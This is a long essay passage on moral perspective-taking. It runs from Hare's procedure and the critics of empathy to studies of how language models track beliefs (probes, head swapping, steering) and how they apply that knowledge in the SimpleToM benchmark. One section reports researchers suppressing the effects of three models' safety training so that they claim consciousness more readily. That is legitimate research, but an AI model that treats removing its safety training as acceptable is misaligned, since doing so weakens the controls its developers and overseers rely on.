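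The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested that the seller should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. His expected result from silence is then (6 − 5 − 4) ÷ 3, or −1, so he should speak up. But Hare didn't want moral reasoning to depend on pretence. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg instead look for a single preference, *x*, that the seller could hold about all three cases while changing his existing preferences as little as possible. They measure the change by the ordinary formula for distance:

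√[(6 − *x*)² + (−5 − *x*)² + (−4 − *x*)²]

This is smallest when *x* is the average, −1, which again means he should speak up. If we instead add up the sizes of the three changes without squaring them, the best *x* is the middle value, −4. The two measures agree here, but they would disagree if the seller were desperate for money and his preference were +12. The average would then be +1, which means he should stay silent, while the middle value would still be −4.

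Taking the average leads to the same conclusion as preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Rabinowicz is puzzled that the measure leading to this result gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't usually have.

There is also a dispute about whose preferences count. Suppose the seller's brother, who has no part in the sale, thinks careless buyers deserve what they get and wants this one to learn a lesson. Hare left open whether such preferences count, so his procedure doesn't fully settle what weight is *due*, even if it explains what giving weight involves. One can accept the general idea without his utilitarian conclusion. In *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, Daskal (2019) defends a restricted version that constrains moral judgements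 but doesn't lead to utilitarianism on its own.

### What the exploiting seller wants

In the fourth step of the procedure, the seller acquires a preference that matches the buyer's. This step would connect representing the buyer's preference with giving it weight. Rabinowicz states the principle behind it, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. According to this principle, someone who fully understands what he would want in an imagined situation already wants the same thing for that situation, just as strongly. Hare thought this was true because of what "I" means, since to think of somebody as myself is already to want that person's preferences satisfied.

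The seller who taps the service sticker knows exactly what the buyer believes and would want, and he uses it against her. He seems to be a counterexample to Conditional Reflection, but Hare could say that he does have the matching preference. If asked whether he would want to hear about the leak in the buyer's place, he might well answer "of course". But that preference is about an imaginary sale, so it doesn't conflict with his plan for the real one. It matters only once he asks what he *ought* to do, and Hare accepted that people can escape the constraints of morality by not asking. So even if Conditional Reflection is true, someone can represent another person's interests without giving them any weight.

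Hare might also say that the seller doesn't really know what the buyer stands to suffer. He limited his claim to knowledge "in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands", and some exploiters probably do avoid picturing the crash. But if anyone who lacks the matching preference lacks the knowledge by definition, no example could count against the claim. The claim would then have no bearing on the ordinary knowledge that false-belief tests measure, which the seller plainly has.

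Conditional Reflection itself is open to doubt. Rabinowicz points out that someone may know he would want to hurt people if he were a sadist, yet not now want to hurt people in that case. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks what stops us from using "I" purely descriptively, so that the seller could think "that would be me" without wanting anything. Rabinowicz suggests that the principle might be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about meaning. A seller who lacked the preference would then be irrational, but could still exist.

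The philosopher Zeno Vendler thought that imagining being the buyer means looking at the *same* sale from her side rather than imagining a different one. That would solve the No-Conflict Problem, because all the preferences would be about one situation. But Rabinowicz replies that Conditional Reflection depends on a person's concern for himself, and it isn't clear why that concern should extend to being somebody else.

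Feeling has a place in Hare's theory as a support for good conduct. He advised parents to give their children sound moral principles together with feelings such as shame and remorse, which make people stick to the principles when tempted. He also thought that representing another person's preference involves wanting something as well as knowing a fact. But he didn't require the seller to feel the buyer's fear or to feel sorry for her.

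### Role-taking in Kohlberg and Habermas

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how moral reasoning develops from childhood, described a similar procedure in the 1970s and called it ideal role-taking. The reasoner imagines being each person in the situation and considers what claims he could make in that position. He then imagines not knowing which of these people he is, asks whether he would still uphold each claim, and acts on the ones he would.

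Kohlberg's usual example was a man whose wife will die without a drug that he can't afford. The druggist who refuses to lower his price could not uphold his claim to the money if he thought he might be the dying wife, but she could still uphold her claim to the drug if she thought she might be the druggist. Similarly, in the car sale, the buyer could uphold the claim to a warning, but the seller could not uphold the claim to keep quiet. Kohlberg's procedure requires judging which claims are reasonable, but it doesn't require adding up preferences.

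The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that nobody could do this properly alone. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of people generally following it. The norm here might be that sellers may keep quiet about defects that buyers haven't noticed. To test it, buyers, passengers and sellers would have to discuss it and be free to object, because a seller who only imagines the others' objections may get them wrong or consider only the ones he can answer.

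Habermas doesn't fit perfectly in this group, because he wrote that such a discussion would fail unless the participants had some empathetic sensitivity to one another. But he regarded this sensitivity as something people need to reach a fair agreement, and the test of the norm is still whether those affected could accept it.

### The case against relying on empathy

Some critics think empathy makes people worse at giving others their due. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Against Empathy* (2011) that people empathise more readily with those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves. He also thinks we can judge an act wrong when there is no particular victim to empathise with, as in tax evasion. He adds that empathy motivates people less than anger or guilt does.

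In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. He cites an experiment in which C. Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about a ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had first imagined her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of other children, even though those children were ahead of her for good reasons, such as greater need.

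The buyer's daughter is in a similar position to the other children on the list. A soft-hearted seller might be moved by the woman in front of him and still not think about her daughter in the back seat, whereas Hare's procedure at least requires him to look for her.

However, neither critic shows that feeling is unnecessary. Prinz believes that moral judgements consist largely of emotions such as anger and guilt, so he rejects empathy but not feeling. Bloom recommends compassion, meaning caring about people without sharing their suffering. This is close to what the report calls concern, and someone who thinks that perspective-taking requires concern could accept nearly everything he writes. Even careful reasoners also give no weight to people they forget, and feelings sometimes draw their attention to those people.

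### The argument from autism

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that empathy can't be essential to morality if some people have little of it and are still conscientious. Philosophers often explain psychopaths' amoral behaviour by their lack of empathy. But researchers also described autistic people as lacking empathy, and autistic people don't seem to be amoral as psychopaths are. Kennett wrote that some of them become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in the blog post *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010). She concluded that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports Immanuel Kant's account of moral agency, which is based on reason, over David Hume's, which is based on feeling.

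Victoria McGeer replied in *Varieties of moral agency* (2008), agreeing that autistic people can be moral agents without much empathy, but she thought that their morality still had an emotional source. Many autistic people care intensely about order and about everyone following the rules, and McGeer saw this as a passion rather than pure respect for reason. If she is right, the case is evidence against requiring empathy, but not against requiring some kind of feeling. It also leaves open whether this passion involves concern for others, since someone could love rules without caring whom they protect.

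The experimental evidence comes from children making fairly simple judgements. In 1996, James Blair tested whether autistic children distinguish moral rules, such as not hurting people, from conventional ones, such as what to wear to school. Children usually think that hurting someone is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but that a teacher can change the dress code. The autistic children appeared to make this distinction whether or not they passed false-belief tasks.

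Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, asked whether such children were making a moral judgement or just reacting to tears. They told stories to seventeen autistic children, each of whom had failed at least one of two standard false-belief tasks, and to fifteen typically developing children aged four and five. In one story, a boy wears pyjamas to school. In another, a girl pulls another girl's hair and makes her cry. In the third, James and Tammy each have a cookie, but James wants both and cries when Tammy eats hers. A child who only reacts to distress should condemn Tammy as well as the girl who pulled hair.

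Both groups of children judged Tammy's behaviour in the cookie story much more favourably than the hair-pulling. After the teacher gave permission, both groups rated wearing pyjamas as neutral on average but still rated hair-pulling as wrong, at −0.41 on a scale from −1 to +1. The autistic children's judgements didn't correlate with their scores on false-belief questions. The cookie story is relevant to the view that perspective-taking requires only giving others' interests due weight, because the children apparently saw that a person's distress doesn't always give him a valid complaint.

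The study is small, and only seven of the autistic children were available for a second set of stories. Permission made both groups more tolerant of both hair-pulling and pyjamas, and the two increases did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the children separate moral from conventional rules is incomplete. The researchers relied on existing diagnoses and did not use formal instruments to assess the severity of the children's autism. They also deliberately left out stories that depend on intentions. A child who can't follow beliefs may see that hair-pulling is wrong and still miss what is wrong with a lie, or with tapping a service sticker.

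It is also uncertain how much empathy autistic people lack. Leslie and colleagues cite studies in which autistic children showed little response to other people's distress, but Blair thought they react normally. If Blair is right, these children have trouble working out what others think but still feel something when others suffer, and their moral judgements could depend on that feeling. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) calls the evidence for an empathy deficit shaky and objects to the ableist assumptions behind it. The post also criticises philosophers who have used the supposed deficit to question whether autistic people are full moral agents.

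The findings are therefore weak evidence that morality does not require feeling. They are better evidence that some moral judgement does not require the ability to pass false-belief tasks, so passing or failing those tasks is a doubtful measure of moral judgement.

### Applying the view to machines

This view does not rule out a system without feelings. Hare's model of perfect moral thinking was an imaginary "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. A language model could in principle engage in moral perspective-taking if it found out what was at stake for the people affected and gave their interests due weight in what it wrote or did.

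On this view, tests of a model's judgements and conduct would be better evidence than false-belief scores. Suppose the seller asks a model to write his advertisement. We could replace the brake leak with a scratched hubcap, make the buyer a scrap dealer who will never drive the car, or mention that a child will ride in it. We could also raise the seller's profit or tell the model that the buyer has already read a mechanic's report. A model that gives others' interests due weight should become more or less insistent on a warning as these facts change, rather than always adding the same warning or dropping it whenever the seller asks.

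On Hare's account, most of perspective-taking consists of discovering that the buyer was mistaken, realising that her daughter was affected and estimating how much each of them would mind. A critic may object that this view makes perspective-taking too easy, since a spreadsheet can add up the numbers in the table without taking anybody's standpoint. But somebody has to do those three things before the spreadsheet has any numbers to add.

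A more serious difficulty is that Hare's fourth step seems to require a being with preferences. The seller can acquire a preference about the imagined sale because he already cares what happens to him. Hare said it was idle to imagine being a stove, since he couldn't care what happened to him if he became one. If a language model cares about nothing, it has no concern for itself to extend to the buyer's case.

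Defenders can appeal to Hare's thin notion of a preference. He treated wanting something as accepting a prescription that it should happen, and a system that reliably followed such a prescription might meet that standard without feeling any desire. But Hare was describing a state of mind, and a critic may deny that the model has one. A safer answer is to drop the step that relies on the reasoner's own preferences. The model that writes the advertisement then needs no row of its own in the table, which still has rows for the seller, the buyer and the daughter. Kohlberg's question about which claims still hold after a change of position doesn't depend on the reasoner's preferences either. This answer preserves the view but loses Hare's explanation of why a reasoner would be moved by the result, so the model's motivation would need another source, presumably its training.

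One objection is that the developer decides how much weight each person's interests get. In Winnie Street's proposal, for example, the model predicts how each response would affect people and then weighs the effects by a principle that someone else supplies. A critic might say that such a model carries out its developer's moral judgement and makes none of its own.

But people don't choose their first moral weights either, and Hare thought that parents should instil them. The weights seem to become a person's own when she can apply them to cases her parents never considered, notice when they conflict, and revise them when somebody shows her that she has overlooked a person's interests. Researchers could test a model for the same abilities. For instance, they could point out the daughter after the model has drafted the advertisement, then check whether it also looks for passengers in the next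 case, where nobody mentions them.

The two cases still differ because a grown woman can reject her upbringing for good, while a developer can retrain a model next week to weigh the seller's profit more heavily. This is a reason not to trust the model to keep weighing interests as it does now, and perhaps to hold the developer responsible for how it weighs them. It is less clearly a reason to deny that the model gives the buyer's safety due weight today. Habermas would object instead that the buyers and their daughters had no say when the developer chose how the model would weigh interests.

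## What a model computes when it solves a false-belief task

A seller has to represent what the car buyer believes and wants before taking her standpoint. A model's correct answer about her belief is only indirect evidence that it represents these things, because there may be other ways to reach that answer.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree largely because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Some mean that a model attributes the same mental states to people as a human observer would. Others mean that it does so by the same kind of computation. Suppose a person infers a mental state *M* from an action *A* by a process *f*, and a model infers *M′* from the same action by a process *f′*. Their behaviour matches if *M* = *M′*, and their computation matches if *f* = *f′*. The machine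 in Ullman's example, which had memorised small products, matched people's answers but not their method.

Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show why the difference matters. A child or an animal that looks in a mirror and touches a red dot on its own forehead apparently recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot is a counterexample to the reasoning behind Kosinski's dilemma, because its behaviour wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children.

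Most of the evidence in the models' favour compares their answers with people's, while most of the evidence against them uses altered stories to show that they reach their answers differently from people. Hu and colleagues point out that both sides could therefore be right about the same model. This explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, because a model that says Sam expects a transparent bag of popcorn to contain chocolate has also failed to match human behaviour, though on a less familiar story.

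It is also unclear which human computation a model would have to match, since psychologists have defended three accounts of how people infer mental states. People may use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to reason backwards from an action to its causes. They may instead imagine making the decision themselves, or go directly from visible cues to a mental state.

Even when a model performs well, its mistakes can reveal that its method differs from people's. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was good at inferring mental states from people's eyes. When the faces were upside down, its errors followed a consistent pattern that was qualitatively different from the human one. This difference did not appear with upright faces.

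### Fruit, films and a causal model

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about people by testing whether a language model has any theory of mind, human-like or not. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. This causal model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, and work equally well in situations that differ only on the surface. Its predictions of actions should also agree with its inferences from actions to mental states.

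In their first task, ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he either likes both fruits or dislikes one of them. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents and recorded the probability the model gave to each container.

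GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a rule-based program that took account of beliefs, desires and distance than with versions that ignored one or more of these. This counts in the model's favour, but the task is easy because the program predicts "box" 85% of the time.

The second task, MovieWorld, has a counterpart to every ContainerWorld problem, so a single causal model should give matching answers on both. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance, and the visitor has beliefs about the genres but can't check them. The researchers also reversed both tasks, giving GPT-4o a person's action and asking it to infer their beliefs, desires or both.

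| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a real theory of mind to produce correlations close to 1. That is too strict, because the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. Someone who opens a box of mixed fruit can take an apple and leave the oranges, but nobody can watch an action-romance and skip the romance. A visitor who dislikes romance might therefore sensibly wait for a pure action film, while the matching choice with fruit would be to open the nearby box. This difference changes the best answer for two of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. Because so few of the answers are "basket", that alone would reduce a perfect reasoner's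 correlation for actions to about 0.8. Waiting an extra 85 minutes may also deter people more than walking fifty steps. The study gives no human correlations for comparison.

Still, 0.48 is well below 0.8, and GPT-4o did worst on desires. False-belief tests would miss that weakness because they rarely require the subject to infer what someone wants. But a seller who knows what the buyer believes about the brakes can't tell what she stands to lose unless he also knows what she wants.

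The last part of the study needs no second world. If GPT-4o predicts that Jason will cross the room only when he thinks the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes, then on learning that he crossed the room, it should infer that he thinks so. Bayes' rule gives the inferences that the model's own predictions imply:

P(mental state | action, other mental states) ∝ P(action, other mental states | mental state) × P(mental state)

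GPT-4o's actual inferences did not match the implied ones. The researchers then tried a more lenient test. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred to explain an action and checked whether it would predict that same action. In both worlds, it fell short of the near-perfect agreement they required. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. The lenient test supports a weaker conclusion, that the predictions and inferences don't fit together as they would if both came from one causal model.

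The study tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. We can't infer much from the results about current reasoning models, which can write down what Jason believes and check it before they answer. But the method would work on any of these models, and it doesn't penalise a model for being unlike people.

### Finding beliefs in a model's activity

Researchers can also look inside a model while it processes a story. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing many attention heads. An attention head is a small component that assigns weights to the words so far and uses the weights to bring information from some of those words to the one the model is processing. Its output is a list of numbers, which researchers can record or change.

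In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of belief in Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The story ends with a statement about what is in the pitcher. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to determine from a single attention head's output whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

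Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues call the two kinds of information the model's own belief and its representation of another's. "Own belief" is too strong a term for information about what is true in a story, since a reader can follow what happens in a novel without believing it.

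A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers pushed the most informative heads towards the pattern for a false statement that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Random pushes of the same kind had almost no effect. The belief information can therefore influence the answers. But without the pushes, Mistral got two-thirds of the false-belief questions wrong, even though some of its heads carried the information needed to answer them correctly.

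*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found that many attention heads in a model that processes video also captured the main character's belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how a model gets from the events to the belief. In its stories, two characters each change the state of an object. The model labels each combination of character, object and state, and when asked about a character, it uses the labels to retrieve the right state. If the text states that one character can see the other, the model forms another label for that relation and uses it to update the observer's belief.

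### Swapping one head at a time

These studies show that models can track what characters believe, but not whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs or whether the model would use it for anything that can go out of date. Sahin and colleagues investigated this in November 2026, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each.

In one of the researchers' stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and plans to come back to it. Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane, either after she has driven off or while she is watching, and the model has to say where she would go to find it. The researchers ran the model on one story and saved the output of a single attention head at the end of the prompt. They then ran it on a matched story, replaced the same head's output at that position with the saved one, and measured how the model's preference between the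 two streets changed. They repeated this for every head.

Their score is a difference of differences:

score = (*L*ₚ − *L*ₒ after the swap) − (*L*ₚ − *L*ₒ before the swap)

Here *L* is a logit, the raw value a model gives to a possible next word before converting these values into probabilities. *L*ₒ is the logit of the correct answer to the second story. *L*ₚ is the logit of the answer that the swap should produce if the head carries the property the researchers are looking for. A positive score means that the swap moved the model towards that answer.

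The matched stories distinguish a head that encodes that Alice's belief is out of date from one that carries only a street name. In the first story, for example, Alice doesn't see the truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in the second she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The correct answer is Elm Avenue in both, so swapping a head that carries only the answer from the first story into the second should change nothing. Swapping a head that encodes an outdated belief should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second story, even though that answer is wrong in both stories. To find the heads that carry the answer, the researchers used pairs of stories that reverse the streets but keep Alice's knowledge the same.

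The heads that registered a mismatch between Alice's belief and the world were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that carried the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups. When two stories differed in both respects, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The same division appeared in Google's Gemma-2-27B. Sahin and colleagues infer that the models solve the task in two stages, in which mid-layer heads detect a mismatch and later heads retrieve the old or the new location accordingly.

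They then replaced Alice with things that have no beliefs:

| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move it |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before the move | A photographer takes a picture after the move |
| Python code | *b* is a separate copy of list *a*, and then *a* changes | *b* is another name for list *a*, so it changes too |

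Largely the same heads detected the mismatch in the belief, photograph and Python code tasks. Across the 1,920 heads, belief scores correlated at 0.90 with code scores and at 0.76 with photograph scores, while photograph and code scores correlated at 0.85. So beliefs overlapped more with code than with photographs, even though the belief and photograph tasks involved the same taco truck.

A correlation doesn't prove that the heads do the same thing in each task, so the researchers steered 22 of the mismatch heads. For each task, they calculated the difference in the heads' average output between outdated and up-to-date prompts, then added it to the heads' output in another task. The table gives the effect on the model's preference as a percentage of the effect from the task's own signal.

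| Task the model was doing | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from other stories about beliefs. Assigning the signals to the wrong heads removed nearly all of the effect. But the transfer was much weaker in some other directions. The belief signal had only about a third of the code signal's effect on Python questions, so the tasks share only part of a mechanism.

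The researchers also tested whether the mismatch signal controls which location the later heads fetch. They took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts and, in false-belief stories, subtracted it at four times its normal strength just before the layers that fetch the answer. The later heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding the difference in true-belief stories had the opposite effect. The answers changed less than the attention did. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 64% on the true-belief stories, but only from 97% to 94% on the false-belief ones, so redirecting the later heads is probably only one of the ways the signal affects the answer.

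These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the shortcut view. If the model had memorised the Sally and Anne plot, we wouldn't expect it to use the same heads for a Python list. The results don't support a dedicated faculty for reading minds either. Sahin and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the model assembles its answer from general-purpose parts. They acknowledge that their stories are simple and regular, so the model could still be following a template, though the template would have to be abstract enough to cover people, photographs and code. They haven't tested the heads on more varied stories, so they can't say whether the same mechanism accounts for the failures on altered ones.

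### What may still be specific to beliefs

Sahin and colleagues caution that failing to find a belief-specific mechanism doesn't show that there isn't one. This caution is especially important given their method, because they swapped the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt. By then, the model may already have worked out from the story what Alice saw and therefore what she knows. It can skip this step for a photograph, where it only has to know when the photographer took it. If some of the model's processing is specific to minds, the step from seeing to knowing is a likely place for it.

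In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied both this step and how models keep beliefs apart from facts. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." By copying small parts of a model's internal activity from one text to another, they found that the model stores a colour in a general-purpose "slot" that doesn't record whether the colour is believed or real. Changing the slot's contents altered answers about the real cup about as much as answers about Anna's belief. A separate "router", active when the question arrives, selects whether the model reports the belief or the fact. The router for beliefs was largely distinct from the one for reality.

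The model filled the slot in two ways. If the text stated Anna's belief, the model stored the colour directly. If the text gave only what she had seen, the model had to derive her belief. In that case, changing whom she saw painting the cup changed the answer 99% of the time. So these models have a process that depends on what a character could see, and a switch that separates her belief from the facts. This is more specific to belief than anything in the taco-truck experiments. But the experiments compared belief with reality, not with an old photograph, and Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that fiction, counterfactuals and statements about other times share the same arrangement. The switch may therefore separate what is actual from what isn't, whether or not anyone believes it.

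All of this concerns one character's belief about one fact. Beliefs about beliefs are harder to study, because a question such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the key is?" often has the same answer as "Where does Ben think the key is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of two newer models with about 30 billion parameters each, therefore sorts its questions by whether a simpler question has the same answer. Head-swapping experiments on nested beliefs will need a similar precaution, or they may identify the heads used to answer the simpler question.

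### The comparison with the human brain

Brain imaging seems to show more specialisation in people. Sahin and colleagues cite studies of the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain's right side. This region responds considerably more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. One of the studies, by Branden Bio and colleagues (2022), found that the region's activity patterns reflect what a person believes but not whether the belief is true.

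The mismatch heads in Qwen have almost the opposite profile. In the Python tests, the similarities among their outputs correlated strongly with whether the list was a separate copy (0.85) and hardly at all with what the right answer was (0.06). The outputs indicate that something is out of date but carry little information about its content. If the standard interpretation of the brain studies is right, people and these models solve the same task in noticeably different ways, so the models resemble people more in behaviour than in computation.

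However, people may use general-purpose processes too. Sahin and colleagues cite a dissenting paper by Alicia Callejas and colleagues (2011), whose title asks whether comparing false beliefs with false photographs tests theory of mind or working memory. Three-year-olds' failure on the outdated-photograph task also suggests that part of children's difficulty has nothing to do with minds. A brain region that responds more to beliefs doesn't have to do all the processing. Adults need memory and attention to answer a question about Sally, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand belief.

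In addition, imaging measures how active a brain region is during a task, whereas swapping heads measures how much each head affects the answer. Other brain regions could respond equally to beliefs and photographs and still be essential to both tasks, but a study that looked only for regions that respond more to beliefs would miss them. So the contrast is suggestive, but it can't show that a model's method is inferior because it is general.

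### An outdated belief and someone who matters

A signal that works in much the same way for Alice, a photograph and a Python list can't by itself mark Alice as someone who matters. In the car sale, a mismatch signal might respond to the buyer's false belief about the brakes just as it would to an out-of-date inspection photograph. The morally important difference is that only the buyer can be hurt. If a model warns her for that reason, something besides this signal must be responsible.

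The experiments measured only how the models chose between two answers, in stories where the most anyone could lose was a plate of tacos. They don't show that models regard people as photographs or give people's interests no weight. A model might process danger to a person elsewhere in its computation, which these researchers weren't looking for.

Finding a belief-specific mechanism wouldn't show concern for the believer either, since the seller who taps the service sticker presumably has one too. This kind of evidence bears on representation, but not on weight or feeling. It also bears to some extent on application, because the steering experiments show that the information can affect an answer.

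### Tracking minds and claiming to have one

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that are better at tracking others' beliefs are also readier to describe themselves as having minds. The two might be linked because, in people, theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself. The researchers took three small models from Meta and Google and suppressed the effects of the safety training that discourages models from claiming consciousness or emotions. They then compared the altered models with the originals on questionnaires about minds and on tests of theory of mind.

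The altered models rated their own consciousness 2.1 points higher and their sentience 1.8 points higher. They also rated chatbots in general 2.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Their theory-of-mind scores did not change significantly, rising by 2.4 and 0.8 percentage points on two tests and falling by 4.2 on the third. The fall was close to statistically significant, so the study doesn't rule out a small connection, but it does show that these models can become much more willing to claim a mind while their ability to track beliefs stays about the same.

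The models' internal activity fits this. In Llama-3-8B, the patterns associated with attributing minds to non-human things moved away from those associated with safe behaviour after the developers trained the model to follow instructions. The patterns associated with theory of mind had almost no relation to safety before or after that training. A model's denial that it has feelings is therefore poor evidence that it can't work out what other people feel, and a model's skill at false-belief tests does little to support its claim to have a mind.

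The safety training also affected how much mind the models attributed to others. The original models attributed less mind to animals than a sample of 500 Americans did. Suppressing the training raised the ratings for chatbots, robots and natural things such as the ocean above the human averages, but the ratings for animals stayed below them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may favour things that resemble themselves, much as people favour things that resemble people. Human decisions affect many animals, and a model could be excellent at predicting where Alice will look for her tacos while underestimating how many other creatures have a point of view.

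## Whether knowing a person's belief changes the model's judgement of that person

The steering experiments showed that information about Alice's belief can change a model's answer about where she will look for her tacos. Judging Alice is a further step, because a model could correctly say that she didn't know something and still blame her for not acting on it.

### Why blame depends on belief

Suppose a woman lends her brother her car, the brakes fail and he is hurt. Before blaming her, most people would want to know what she believed about the brakes. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *Neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, studied such judgements by varying belief and outcome separately. In their stories, somebody either caused harm or didn't, and either believed they were causing harm or didn't. Applied to the borrowed car, the design gives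 four cases:

| | The brakes hold | The brakes fail |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the brakes are sound | No harm | Accidental harm |
| She thinks the brakes will fail | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Someone who judged only by outcomes would blame a person for causing harm by accident and excuse a failed attempt to cause it, while someone who judged only by beliefs would do the opposite. They would agree whenever the person's belief matched the outcome, so researchers learn most from accidents and failed attempts. False-belief tests focus on mistaken characters for the same reason.

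People consider both belief and outcome when they judge someone. Participants in the 2007 study condemned attempted harm even though nobody got hurt. Those cases also produced the most activity in the right temporoparietal junction, the brain region that responds strongly to stories about false beliefs. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, intentions affected the ratings somewhat more than outcomes did, and participants judged accidental harm more permissible than intentional harm. The institutionalised adolescents judged accidents more harshly than the comparison group did.

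*Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* describes a study in which children who passed a false-belief task were more likely to judge an accidental wrongdoer leniently. It adds that passing takes general mental skills, which might explain part of the link. If models resembled these children, a high score on false-belief questions would be a fair sign that they excuse people who couldn't have known better.

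Early studies of models' moral judgements don't settle whether knowing a person's belief changes how a model judges that person. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated ten stories for whether an action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Both kinds of rating correlated positively with people's. But the stories varied whether the harm was avoidable and whether it was a means to the agent's goal, not whether the agent knew about it. *MoCa* (2023) examined an agent's awareness in its stories about what caused an event, but not in its stories about what is morally permissible. Published tests of current models on all four of Young's cases are hard to find. There is much more evidence about cases where people do something unfortunate because they don't know a fact.

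### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Most of that evidence comes from a test by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, which they later extended to newer models for publication at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Every story has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

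- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The first question tests explicit theory of mind. The other two test applied theory of mind, because they don't mention what Mary knows.

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model can't rely on them as cues. It has to infer, for instance, that nobody can see through a Pringles can. The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including health products whose limitations the sellers hide and second-hand goods with hidden flaws. The example of the buyer whose car has a leaking brake line would also fit among these.

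Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 for which three crowdworkers all agreed that the character was unlikely to notice the hidden fact, and that one of the two possible actions made sense only if the character knew the fact and the other only if they didn't. They tested 21 models. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50% on each question.

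| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

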